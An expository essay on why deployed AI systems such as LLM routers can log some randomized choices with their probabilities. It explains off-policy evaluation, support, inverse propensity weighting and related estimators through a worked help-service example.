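# Why deployed AI systems should make some choices at random so that they can be evaluated later

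## What a deployed system's records leave out

Many deployed AI systems make the same kind of small decision repeatedly. A news site picks the story for the top of its page, a search engine picks advertisements, and a chat service picks which of several language models will answer a question. The operator usually records each decision and its result, and later wants to use those records to judge another way of deciding. But each record holds only the result of the choice the system made. If the site showed a reader a story about football, the records don't show whether the same reader would have clicked on a story about the election. Researchers call this *partial feedback*, or *bandit feedback*, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler who plays one machine learns only what that machine pays.

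One remedy is to have the system make a small share of its choices at random and record the probability of each choice. The records then include results for choices the system would otherwise never have made, and an evaluator can use them to estimate how a different rule would have done. However, some of the random choices will be worse than the usual one. Randomness also seems to conflict with the requirement, often raised by auditors, courts and users, that the same case should get the same decision.

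### Two assistants and 20,000 requests

For example, companies now routinely use software called a router to choose which language model answers a question. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, from August 2025, describes a router that sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare released a router in September 2026. Its *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) explains that a classifier rates the complexity of each request, and the router balances expected quality against price. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that, on the company's own benchmark, the router had a success rate ten points below that of the strong model Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. A tester can easily make this comparison on a benchmark by running every model on every question, but it is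 harder on live traffic because the router normally sends each request to only one model.

Suppose a help service receives 20,000 requests, half of them simple (a forgotten password) and half hard (a disputed refund). The service has two assistants, a cheap one, A, and a strong one, B. A fixed rule sends every simple request to A and every hard request to B, and after each reply the service records whether the customer's problem was resolved. Later, managers see the bill for B and ask what would have happened if every request had gone to A.

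| | Outcomes recorded for A | Outcomes recorded for B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 10,000 | 0 |
| Hard requests | 0 | 10,000 |

Management's question is about A, and half of the column for A is empty. That half would still be empty after two million requests under the same rule, because the rule sends no hard requests to A.

The service could run the old hard requests through A now, but this costs money, and since no customer ever received those replies, somebody would have to guess which of them would have solved the problem. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) argue in *Causal LLM Routing* that methods that need every model's result for every query are impractical, because running all the models is too expensive and new models arrive too fast for anyone to keep such a dataset current. Real deployments instead produce large amounts of data with one model's result per query.

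Router designers know about this gap, but their deployed systems mostly don't fill it. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that trains under partial feedback. During training, it picks a model at random, using probabilities it computes for each prompt. Once deployed, it always picks the model with the highest probability, so its logs would have the same empty cells as the help service's table.

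The routing software LiteLLM is a more mixed case. In *Auto Router v2*, its chief executive, Dholakia (2026), argues for "a fixed, versioned mapping" from the type of request to the model, because an engineer can then work out why a response suddenly cost four times as much. The software can optionally pick at random, but only within a tier, for instance between two cheap models that both handle simple requests. The sample log lines list the reason for the decision, the tier, the score and the chosen model, but no probability.

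### The vocabulary of evaluation

The standard terms come from research on *contextual bandits*, a mathematical model of a system that repeatedly observes a situation, makes one choice and receives one result. The *context* is the information available when the system chooses, the *action* is the choice, and the *outcome* is the measured result, often called the reward. A *policy* is a rule that maps a context to an action, or to probabilities over actions. π(a | x) is the probability that policy π picks action a in context x. The help service's fixed rule is a policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, with π(A | simple) = 1 and π(A | hard) = 0.

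The *logging policy* is the policy that was running when the data was recorded. The *target policy* is the one whose results somebody wants to estimate, here "send everything to A". The *propensity* of an action is the probability with which the logging policy chose it in a given context. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) point out in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that nobody has to estimate propensities if the operator set them.

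The *value* of a policy is its average outcome over the contexts that arrive. With half the requests simple and half hard, the value of sending everything to A is

V(all to A) = ½ × (A's success rate on simple requests) + ½ × (A's success rate on hard requests).

The help service can read the first success rate off its log. It has no data at all on the second.

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the value of a target policy from data recorded under a different policy. In their lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, Agarwal and Kakade (2019) call this "a counterfactual question" about what would have happened if the target policy had been running while the data was collected. They add that the answer works as a forecast only if conditions stay the same. For example, an accurate estimate for March can fail to predict April's results if the company launches a confusing product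 on April 1.

The alternative is an *A/B test*, a live experiment that assigns users or requests at random to two or more policies. The help service could send a random half of its customers to the existing rule and the other half to A alone, then compare the results. This is a good method and a more direct one, but it is slow and expensive. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) worked on advertisement placement for Microsoft's search engine Bing. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, they reported that each experiment typically took a couple of months and required a complete implementation of the proposed change, and that the volume of traffic limited how many experiments they could run. An A/B test also exposes real people to an untried policy. Douglas and colleagues therefore place off-policy evaluation before live testing, to screen candidate policies in fields such as medicine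 and advertising where a live trial can be costly or unethical.

A more important difference for later evaluation is that someone has to choose the policies in an A/B test before it starts. Management asked about A after the system had already handled the 20,000 requests.

### Why comparing averages does not help

Comparing A's average success rate with B's can be misleading. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) explain that if a router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model can look worse in the log merely because its queries were harder. They call such logs "policy-induced", meaning that a past policy, not chance, decided which model got which query.

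Bottou and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an old comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and a less invasive procedure through the skin. Each group had 350 patients. Surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and the less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large stones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small stones, who tend to recover under either treatment. Stone size was a *confounder*, something that influenced both the choice of treatment and the result.

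In that case an analyst can correct the comparison. Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones. Applying each treatment's success rates by stone size to all 700 gives about 83% for surgery and 78% for the other procedure, almost exactly the reverse of the raw figures. This correction has two requirements. The first is data on each treatment for each stone size, which exists because the doctors used both treatments on both groups. The help service's rule sent each kind of request to only one assistant, so there is no success rate for A on hard requests.

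The repair also works only if stone size was the sole confounder. The surgeons may also have considered age or general health, and the table has no column for either. Bottou and colleagues say the real problem is the confounders that nobody knows about. Choosing the treatment at random deals with those too, because a coin toss doesn't depend on the patient's age, health or anything else.

Tsiourvas and colleagues state the two requirements formally, as assumptions of their method for learning from logs. *Ignorability* means that, among requests with the same recorded context, the choice of model was unrelated to how well each model would have done. *Support* means that every model had a nonzero probability of being chosen for every kind of request. A fixed rule makes it hard to satisfy both. If the log contains everything the rule used, ignorability holds but support fails, because requests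 with identical contexts always went to the same model. If requests that look similar in the log went to different models, something outside the log made the difference, and ignorability is in doubt.

### Three kinds of randomness

Chatbots are already random, but mostly not in a way that supplies the information missing from their records.

*Deliberate randomness in the action* is the kind an evaluator needs. The help service might change its rule so that each hard request has a one-in-twenty chance of going to A. The operator chooses that probability and can record it in the log, and the random draw doesn't depend on anything about the customer.

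*Sampling inside a generative model* happens as the model writes. A language model produces text in small units called tokens. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities and usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-support agent that has about a 64% chance of looking up the order, 20% of escalating the case, 14% of asking a clarifying question and 2% of denying the request. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favor the highest-scoring options. Halving the temperature raises the chance of looking up the order to 87%, while doubling the original temperature lowers it to 45%.

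In the help service, this kind of sampling changes the wording of A's replies, and sometimes their quality, but it never sends a hard request to A. In the toy agent, sampling does determine the action, because each action is a single token. Real models split a name such as "escalate_case" into several tokens, and many write out their reasoning first. The probability of the action is then the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that would have led to it, and an ordinary log contains the probability of at most one of those texts.

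*Accidental variation* comes from hardware and software. At temperature zero a model always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same text. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested this by asking a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because a server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on other people's traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and rounding then produces slightly different scores. With software that keeps the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

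Such accidents are a poor substitute for deliberate randomization. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured their effect on token probabilities across several chips and models, and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If a language model does the routing, accidental variation will therefore probably change where some borderline requests go but not the clear-cut ones, and management asked mostly about the clear-cut hard requests. The probability of a change is also unknown. It depends on server load, which may well vary with the time of day. The mix of customers may vary with it too, which would make time of day a confounder.

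### The argument in five premises

The case for building deliberate randomness into deployed systems runs as follows.

1. **The outcomes of untaken actions go unseen.** This is partial feedback, and it holds for any system that acts once per case. The exceptions are systems where an operator can compute the outcome of every action afterwards, as on a benchmark with known answers.

2. **Later evaluation needs those outcomes.** An operator who only wants to know how the current rule is doing can average the log and stop there. Any question about a different rule concerns actions that the current rule didn't take, at least in the cases where the two rules disagree.

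3. **A fixed rule supplies them only through assumptions that its own data cannot check.** The service could assume, say, that A does 20 points worse on hard requests than on simple ones, but nothing in its log bears on whether that is true. The problem is common. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, count fixed logging policies among the "challenging but prevalent" situations that existing methods cannot handle, and propose borrowing logs from other domains, which brings in assumptions of its own about how the domains resemble each other. For systems that rank items, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) identifies bias as the dominant error under a fixed rule. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and collecting more of the same data doesn't shrink it.

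4. **Small amounts of recorded randomness supply them at a bounded cost.** If the help service sends a random one in twenty of all its requests to the assistant that its rule would have passed over, about 1,000 customers get a different assistant, and about 500 of those are hard requests that reach A. Even if every one of the 1,000 replies failed where the usual assistant would have succeeded, the overall success rate would drop by only five percentage points. The bound applies to the average, however. It is little comfort where a single bad choice can do serious harm, and a smaller share of random choices also means less data on the actions in question.

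5. **Randomness need not make decisions irreproducible.** Computers normally draw random numbers from a deterministic algorithm, and Hydari and Iqbal show that the same starting number, model, inputs and computing conditions give the same draws and the same result. An operator who records the starting number can therefore repeat the draw that sent a particular customer to A. Whether a repeatable lottery satisfies someone who objects to having been in a lottery at all is a separate matter, and repeatability doesn't settle it.

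## When a fixed rule makes a question unanswerable

Support is a condition on two policies together: the one that produced the log and the one somebody wants to evaluate. Write π₀ for the logging policy and π for the target. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the standard definition. The logging policy has full support for the target if

π₀(a | x) > 0 for every context x and action a with π(a | x) > 0.

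In every context, the logging policy must have some chance of taking each action the target policy might take. The help service fails this test for "send everything to A", because π(A | hard) = 1 and π₀(A | hard) = 0.

The support condition requires the deployed rule to have some chance of making every choice the target rule might make. A fixed rule meets this condition only when the target is the same rule, because in each context it gives one choice probability 1 and every other choice probability 0.

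The condition applies only to actions that the target sometimes takes. If a hospital's rule excludes a drug for pregnant patients, and every rule under consideration keeps that exclusion, the evaluator needs no data on how the drug affects those patients. The evaluator does need that data if a candidate rule would relax the exclusion. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, names hard eligibility rules and safety constraints as common causes of missing support. For example, clinical guidelines rule out a treatment for some patients, and advertising systems show certain ads only when fixed criteria are met. Natsubori and colleagues add new actions as another cause. An assistant released in June has a propensity of zero throughout the May log, because the system could not have chosen it in May, even at random.

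### Two worlds with the same log

Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, begin with the simplest case. If a system always takes action 1, evaluating a policy that always takes action 2 is "hopeless". Their Theorem 1 shows that evaluation can still fail even when the system takes every action often.

The proof uses a small example with two equally likely contexts, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. The logging policy is π(x) = x, so it takes action 0 in context 0 and action 1 in context 1. The target policy, h(x) = 1 − x, does the opposite. The context and action fully determine the outcome, but they do so differently in two possible worlds, D and D′. The bold figures are the outcomes recorded under the logging policy.

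| | D, action 0 | D, action 1 | D′, action 0 | D′, action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context 0 | **0** | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Context 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | **1** |

In both worlds, the log is a random sequence of two kinds of record: (context 0, action 0, outcome 0) and (context 1, action 1, outcome 1). The target policy would instead take action 1 in context 0 and action 0 in context 1. Both choices give outcome 0 in D and outcome 1 in D′, so the policy's value is 0 in D and 1 in D′. Since outcomes range from 0 to 1, these values are as far apart as possible.

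No evaluation method can avoid this problem, because every method computes its answer from the log, and D and D′ have identical logs. A method that answers 0.2 is wrong by 0.2 in D and by 0.8 in D′. The safest answer is 0.5, which is wrong by half the scale in both, and a million more records wouldn't reduce that error. Statisticians say that the target's value is *not identified*. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) describes identification as the question of whether one could learn the value from infinite data.

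Support concerns combinations of context and action, and half of the combinations never occurred here. A manager at the help service could miss this by checking only how many requests each assistant handled, because the logging policy took each action half the time and both totals are 10,000.

The theorem shows only that such cases exist. A context-dependent logging policy can favor B for hard requests and still avoid the problem if it keeps A's probability above zero. Langford and colleagues also prove that evaluation can work if the system chose its actions without regard to the context and took each one often enough.

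### What the standard estimator reports

An analyst who runs the usual software on a log without support may get no warning. The most common estimator is *inverse propensity weighting*. It multiplies each recorded outcome r by the ratio of the target's probability to the logging policy's probability for the recorded action, and averages over the n records:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ r × π(a | x) / π₀(a | x).

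Suppose A resolved 90% of the simple requests. For the target "send everything to A", each simple request has a weight of 1/1 = 1. Each hard request went to B, which the target never uses, so its weight is 0/1 = 0. The estimate is 9,000 successes divided by 20,000 requests, or 0.45. That is correct only if A would have failed on every hard request.

This is a general property of the estimator. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* states it as a theorem for systems that rank items, and in the notation used here it reads

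bias = − (average over contexts of Σ π(a | x) × q(x, a)),

where the sum runs over the unsupported actions and q(x, a) is the average outcome of action a in context x. The estimator thus counts unsupported actions as worth zero. If A would in fact resolve 60% of hard requests, the true value is 0.75 and the bias is −0.30.

The paper's toy example has three items, which a page can show in six possible orders. The logging policy always shows the first order. The new policy shows that order with probability 0.1 and spreads the remaining 0.9 over the other five. The only usable weight is 0.1/1 = 0.1, and the other five are undefined because they divide by zero. If all six orders earned the same revenue, the estimate would be a tenth of that revenue.

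The error is an underestimate only because zero is the worst outcome in these examples. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that the estimator's performance depends on where zero falls in the range of outcomes. Suppose the help service records the same information using 0 for a resolved request and −1 for an unresolved one. Zero is now the best outcome, so the estimator treats every hard request as if A had resolved it. The estimate becomes −0.05, equivalent to a success rate of 95%, whereas the same formula gave 45% from the same log under the original coding.

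This matters even more when software uses the estimates to search for a good policy. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, outcomes run from −1 to 0, a good policy has a value of −0.1, and a bad one has a value of −0.7. If the bad policy chooses unsupported actions 60% of the time, the estimate can miss up to 0.6 of its 0.7 average loss. The bad policy then looks as good as the good one, and the software may pick it even with unlimited data.

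The usual margin of error does not reveal the problem. For the estimate of 0.45 from 20,000 requests, the ordinary 95% confidence interval is only about plus or minus 0.7 percentage points. Douglas and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the log contains only actions the target would never take. The estimate is then exactly zero, with zero variance. The help service would get this same useless result if it tried to estimate the effect of swapping the two assistants.

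An operator with recorded propensities can still find out how much is missing, though not what the missing outcomes were. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected average weight plus the share of the target's choices that lack support equals 1. In the help service, the weights are 1 for half of the requests and 0 for the other half, so they average 0.5, and the unsupported share is also 0.5. In the ranking example, the average weight is 0.1 and the unsupported share is 0.9.

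### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can avoid overstating what the log shows by reporting a range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits a policy's value into the part that comes from supported choices, which the log can be used to estimate, and the part that comes from unsupported ones, which it can't. The analyst finds the ends of the range by assuming the lowest and then the highest possible outcome for the unsupported choices. The economist Charles Manski introduced bounds of this kind in 1990.

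For the help service, let q be A's unknown success rate on hard requests. Then

V(all to A) = ½ × 0.90 + ½ × q,

and since q lies somewhere between 0 and 1, the value lies between 0.45 and 0.95. The gap of 0.50 is the unsupported share multiplied by the range of possible outcomes. A longer log would pin down the figure of 0.90 more exactly, but it would leave the gap as it is, because half of all requests carry no information about the question.

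Bottou and colleagues made this distinction by using two confidence intervals for Bing's advertising system. One reflects the limited number of records, and when it is wide, the remedy is to collect more data in the same way. The other reflects choices that the system explored too little, and when it is wide, they advise changing how the data is collected.

Bounds can settle some practical questions. If a candidate rule differs from the current one on only 2% of requests, switching can lower the success rate by at most two percentage points, and an operator may accept that for a large saving. But worst-case bounds computed from a fixed rule's log can't show that a different rule is better or worse, because wherever the two rules disagree, the unseen average outcome might be the same as the recorded one. For example, if B resolves 80% of hard requests, moving them all to A could lower the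 overall success rate by as much as 40 points or raise it by as much as 10.

### Rare actions and unrecorded reasons

An action that the logging policy takes very rarely causes a different problem from one it never takes. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang et al., 2026) separates the two cases across fields from chemistry to climate science. An analyst can only put bounds on the value of an action the policy never takes. If the policy takes the action very rarely, the analyst can still estimate its value, but the estimate may be very noisy.

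Suppose the service sends one hard request in 10,000 to A at random. Support now holds. Among 10,000 hard requests, A will handle about one, and that outcome will be given a weight of 10,000 to represent them all. The estimate is correct on average but too noisy to be useful with so few cases. Unlike under the fixed rule, collecting more data helps, and after ten million hard requests A would have handled about 1,000. A short log can look the same in both situations, because A may by chance have received no hard requests, and then only the recorded probabilities distinguish them.

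Support is also harder to achieve when a system makes several decisions in a row, because one unsupported step leaves the whole sequence unsupported. If a target policy has a 10% chance of taking an unlogged action at each of ten steps, about 65% of its sequences will contain at least one such action.

Confounding, as in the kidney-stone comparison, is a separate problem because it can arise even with full support. Suppose staff at the help service pass half of the hard requests to A, choosing those that seem manageable, and don't record why. A might succeed on 80% of these requests, but it would succeed on only 50% if it received every hard request. Unlike missing support, confounding may not be detectable from the log.

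### Filling the gap with a predictive model

The service has thousands of records, so it could train a model to predict how A would do on hard requests. This is the *direct method*, which *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) describes in two steps. The analyst first fits a model that predicts the outcome from the context and the action. For each recorded context, the analyst then uses the model to predict the outcome of the action that the target would take, and averages these predictions. The method needs no propensities, and it always produces an estimate.

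In the help service, that number depends on something the log cannot supply. Take a simple model in which the success rate is 90% for A on simple requests, changes by h points if the request is hard, and changes by b points if B handles it. The log shows that B resolves 80% of hard requests, so h + b must equal −10. Many pairs of numbers satisfy this:

| Effect of a hard request (h) | Effect of using B (b) | Predicted rate for A on hard requests | Predicted value of sending everything to A |
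|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | +50 | 30% | 0.60 |
| −10 | 0 | 80% | 0.85 |
| −5 | −5 | 85% | 0.875 |

All three versions fit the log perfectly. Testing them on held-back data, the usual safeguard in machine learning, can't separate them, because those records also contain only simple requests for A and hard requests for B. Software will choose one of them for reasons unrelated to customers. Ridge regression, a standard technique that shrinks estimated effects toward zero, would select the last row if it penalized both effects equally, making the expensive assistant look worse than the cheap one.

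Real models use much richer information, such as the text of the request, and some simple requests may closely resemble hard ones, in which case extrapolation can work well. Sachdeva and colleagues found that the predictive model was quite good in tests on image-classification and credit-card data, but that the methods relying on it became substantially worse when the model had fewer input features. They call the biases that a wrong model introduces "fundamentally unknown", and Khan and colleagues describe the assumption that a model extrapolates accurately as "strong and unverifiable".

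Dudík and colleagues note that the analyst fits the model without reference to the target policy, which adds to the risk because the model may be accurate mainly in regions that don't matter for the question. A fixed rule also produces data that cover each action in only a limited range of contexts. Narita and colleagues note that this lack of full support makes the bias particularly severe.

Combining the model with weighting does not solve the problem. The *doubly robust* estimator of Dudík and colleagues starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with recorded outcomes wherever the target's action appears in the log. If an action never appears in the log, there are no outcomes to correct its prediction, so the estimator uses the prediction unchanged.

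*Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) tested how large the errors can be by comparing estimates with the actual click rates of six ad-ranking policies that had each served live traffic at Meta. Propensities were unavailable because auctions, filters and business rules alter the ranking model's choices before an ad appears, so the researchers estimated the weights with a classifier. Three versions of the direct method missed the true click rates by 11.6% to 14.1% on average, while the methods that weighted recorded outcomes missed by 1.9% to 4.1%. However, weighting alone identified the best of the five candidates only 24% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and the best method reached only 44%. The top candidates were almost tied, and the researchers concluded that this set should go to an A/B test.

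Malmir and colleagues also derive a limit on the direct method's error. Most terms in this limit can shrink as the log grows, but the share of the candidate's choices with little or no support, multiplied by the largest possible outcome, does not. As a rule of thumb for very large logs, the company can trust the offline choice if twice this product, for the worst-supported candidate, is below the loss it will tolerate. Otherwise, it should run an A/B test. With half of the target's choices unsupported, the help service would have to run the test under any meaningful tolerance.

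Khan and colleagues take a middle way between trusting a model and assuming nothing. They assume only that the average outcome changes gradually as the context changes, by at most L for each unit of distance (a *Lipschitz condition*). Suppose the help service scores complexity from 0 to 1, with requests spread evenly, and sends everything below 0.5 to A. In the log, A's success rate falls steadily from 100% at score 0 to 80% at score 0.5. If the rate never changes by more than 4 points per 0.1 of score, A must resolve between 60% and 100% of requests at score 1, and between 70% and 90% of hard requests on average. The value of sending everything to A then lies between 0.80 and 0.90, a much narrower range than the 0.45 to 0.95 possible without the assumption. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) uses the same kind of assumption to bound the effects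 of treatment policies where data on some treatments are missing.

Khan and colleagues tried this on news records from Yahoo, which had picked featured articles at random. They deleted records to imitate a rule that withheld weaker articles from users who were unlikely to click, and then evaluated rules that withheld them from fewer users. In 4.3% to 16.8% of visits, the new rules could make choices that the imitated rule never made. A predictive model alone overestimated the value of the new rules. The smoothness bounds corrected for this, and with L = 1 they were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds.

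But someone has to choose L. It must be at least as large as the steepest change in the log, though outcomes may change faster where there are no data. If A lacks access to the refund system, its success rate might drop sharply at a complexity score of 0.6, and a log that stops at 0.5 would not show it.

A little randomization would test all of these assumptions. Suppose about 500 of the 10,000 hard requests go to A at random. If A resolves 60% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, and the estimated value of sending everything to A is 0.75, plus or minus 0.02. Those 500 results would also show that the ridge regression's prediction of 85% was wrong.

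## How recorded probabilities yield estimates of other policies

Suppose the help service adds an exploration rate, ε, of 0.10 to its rule. For one request in ten, selected at random, the system picks A or B with equal probability instead of following the rule. A hard request then goes to A with probability 0.05 and to B with probability 0.95. For a simple request, these probabilities are reversed. The system records each choice along with the probability of making it.

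Of the next 10,000 hard requests, about 500 go to A. Suppose A resolves 300 of them. Each hard request had a one-in-twenty chance of reaching A, so each one that did stands for 20 hard requests. The 300 successes therefore stand for 300 / 0.05 = 6,000 successes. The estimated success rate if A had handled every hard request is 6,000 / 10,000 = 0.60.

This is inverse propensity weighting, the same method that gave a wrong answer on the fixed rule's log. For the target "send everything to A", a hard request that went to A has a weight of 1 / 0.05 = 20, and one that went to B has a weight of 0. On the simple side, A handles 9,500 requests and resolves 8,550 of them, each with a weight of 1 / 0.95. The estimate for the whole target is

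(8,550 / 0.95 + 300 / 0.05) / 20,000 = 0.75.

Without assumptions, the fixed rule's log could only place this number between 0.45 and 0.95.

### Why the weights give the right average

Take a single context x, and let q(x, a) be the average outcome of action a in that context. The logging policy picks a with probability π₀(a | x), and the estimator multiplies the outcome by π(a | x) / π₀(a | x). On average, a record with context x therefore contributes

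Σ π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × q(x, a) = Σ π(a | x) × q(x, a).

The logging probabilities cancel, leaving the average outcome the target policy would have had in context x. Averaging this over the contexts that arrive gives the target policy's value, so the estimator is unbiased as long as the support condition holds. The proof requires no assumptions about how customers behave, because the q values can be anything.

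The estimate assumes that the recorded probabilities are the true ones. Suppose a load balancer downstream diverts a random one in five of A's requests to B, so the true probability of reaching A is 0.04 but the log still shows 0.05. A now handles 400 hard requests and resolves 240, and the estimate drops from 0.60 to 0.48. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give a general formula for the size of this bias. It is the average, over the target policy's choices, of the true outcome multiplied by one minus the ratio of the true probability to the recorded one. Here it is 0.60 × (1 − 0.04 / 0.05) = 0.12.

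### How much a weighted log is worth

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one log. Each hard request contributes 20 to the sum if it goes to A and A resolves it, which happens 3% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The variance of one contribution is 20² × 0.03 − 0.60² = 11.64, so the standard error of the average, the typical size of its chance error, is √(11.64 / 10,000), or about 0.034. This is less precise than an ordinary average of 500 replies from A, which would have a standard error of 0.022. About 206 replies would be enough for an ordinary average to reach 0.034.

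*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives a formula for this error that explains the remaining loss of precision. The variance is the sum of two parts. The first, 4.8 here, comes from the outcomes, because A resolves some requests and fails on others. The second, 6.84 here, comes from the random draws of the actions. So more than half of the variance arises because the number of requests that reach A varies by chance around 500.

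A common summary of how much a log can tell about a particular target is the *effective sample size*:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, interpret the effective sample size as the number of records from the target policy itself that would give an equally good estimate, provided the analyst uses the self-normalized estimator described below. The help service's 20,000 new records have an effective sample size of 19,000 for the old rule, which the service mostly followed, and about 1,900 for "send everything to A". The usefulness of a log therefore depends on which policy is being evaluated.

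The formula uses only the weights, so an analyst can compute it before seeing any outcomes. But it doesn't reveal missing support. For the fixed rule's log and the target "send everything to A", it gives 10,000, which looks adequate, so the analyst has to check the average weight first.

The effective sample size can fall sharply when there are more actions. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes Microsoft's virtual support agent. With 20 possible actions and ε = 0.1, each action that the current policy doesn't prefer has a probability of 0.005 and so a weight of 200. For a target that agrees with the current policy half the time and otherwise acts at random, the effective sample size is 1% of the log, or about 10,000 for a million conversations.

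The accuracy of an estimate depends on the target policy as much as on the log. Karampatziakis and colleagues found that penalizing a new policy during training for departing from the logging policy could raise its effective sample size fivefold with little change in its average outcome. Douglas and colleagues compared two logging policies in a simulation where the target policy chose among the 10 best of 10,000 items. A logging policy that picked uniformly from all 10,000 needed 100,000 records to match the accuracy of 1,000 records from one that concentrated on ten items with high predicted success, because only one uniform record in a thousand showed an item the target would use.

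### Reducing the noise

The *self-normalized* estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. In the example, the 500 weights of 20 sum to exactly 10,000, so the estimate is again 0.60. Suppose 530 hard requests had reached A by chance, and A had resolved 318 of them, again 60%. The plain estimate would be 0.636, while the self-normalized one would still be 0.60. Self-normalizing removes the variance that comes from how many requests reach A, which lowers the standard error from 0.034 to about 0.022.

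Self-normalizing also keeps the estimate within the possible range. If only 100 hard requests arrive, and A receives eight and resolves six, the plain estimate is a success rate of 120%, while the self-normalized one is 75%. The self-normalized estimator has a small bias, which disappears as the log grows. In simulations reported in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023), self-normalizing reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, changed it little in others, and slightly increased it in a few.

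The self-normalized estimate can also mislead. On the fixed rule's log, its value for "send everything to A" is 0.90, which is A's success rate on simple requests. Dividing by the sum of the weights amounts to assuming that A would do equally well on the hard requests it never received.

*Clipping* limits the largest weights. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 hard requests involve legal threats, and the service sends each of those to A with probability 0.001. Usually none of them reaches A. If one does and A resolves it, that request has a weight of 1,000 and raises the estimate by 10 percentage points. Leaving out all such requests lowers the estimate by at most one point on average, because they are only 1% of the total. An analyst will usually prefer that small, known error to an occasional large one.

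Bottou and colleagues clipped weights in this way for Bing's advertisements, setting any weight above a limit to zero. They report very consistent results with the limit at the fifth-largest observed weight, although in theory the analyst should choose the limit before seeing the data. The bias is at most the largest possible outcome multiplied by one minus the average clipped weight, so the analyst can include this bound in the margin of error.

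Clipping does harm when most of the information comes from requests with large weights. In the main example, every useful hard request has a weight of 20, so clipping the weights at 10 would halve the estimate to 0.30. Karampatziakis and colleagues call clipping a temporary fix and recommend better exploration as the lasting one. Another option is to use a model's prediction wherever the weight is too large. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) derives a formula for the threshold at which to switch, balancing the model's bias against the variance of the weights.

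For each record, the doubly robust estimator takes the model's prediction for the target's action and adds the weight multiplied by the model's error on the recorded action. With 500 randomized requests, it can now correct the ridge regression's prediction of 85% for A on hard requests:

0.85 + 20 × (300 − 0.85 × 500) / 10,000 = 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60.

A model that was wrong by 25 points thus does not distort the average. It even makes the estimate more precise, because the weights now multiply the differences between outcomes and predictions, which tend to be smaller than the outcomes. The standard error is about 0.024, and a model that correctly predicted 60% would lower it to 0.022.

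| Estimator for A on hard requests | Estimate | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.60 | 0.034 | None if the probabilities are right |
| Self-normalized | 0.60 | 0.022 | Small, and shrinks as the log grows |
| Weights capped at 10 | 0.30 | 0.017 | −0.30 |
| Doubly robust, model predicts 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.024 | None if the probabilities or the model are right |

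If both the probabilities and the model are wrong, the bias of the doubly robust estimate depends on the product of the two errors. With the faulty load balancer it would come to 0.65, compared with 0.48 for plain weighting. Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public classification datasets in which every example's correct label was known. They simulated a system that guesses a label at random and learns only whether that guess was right, and repeated the simulation 500 times for each dataset. Weighting and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had the smaller error. The predictive model alone had a much larger bias.

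None of these refinements replaces data on the rare action. Yin and colleagues note that plain weighting is the best possible method in the worst case when contexts are too varied to learn a good model of the outcomes.

### One log against many A/B tests

An A/B test could also have answered the help service's question about A. A randomized log is more useful when there are many policies to evaluate, because a record can contribute to the estimate for every policy that might have taken the recorded action, whereas an ordinary A/B test uses each record for only one policy.

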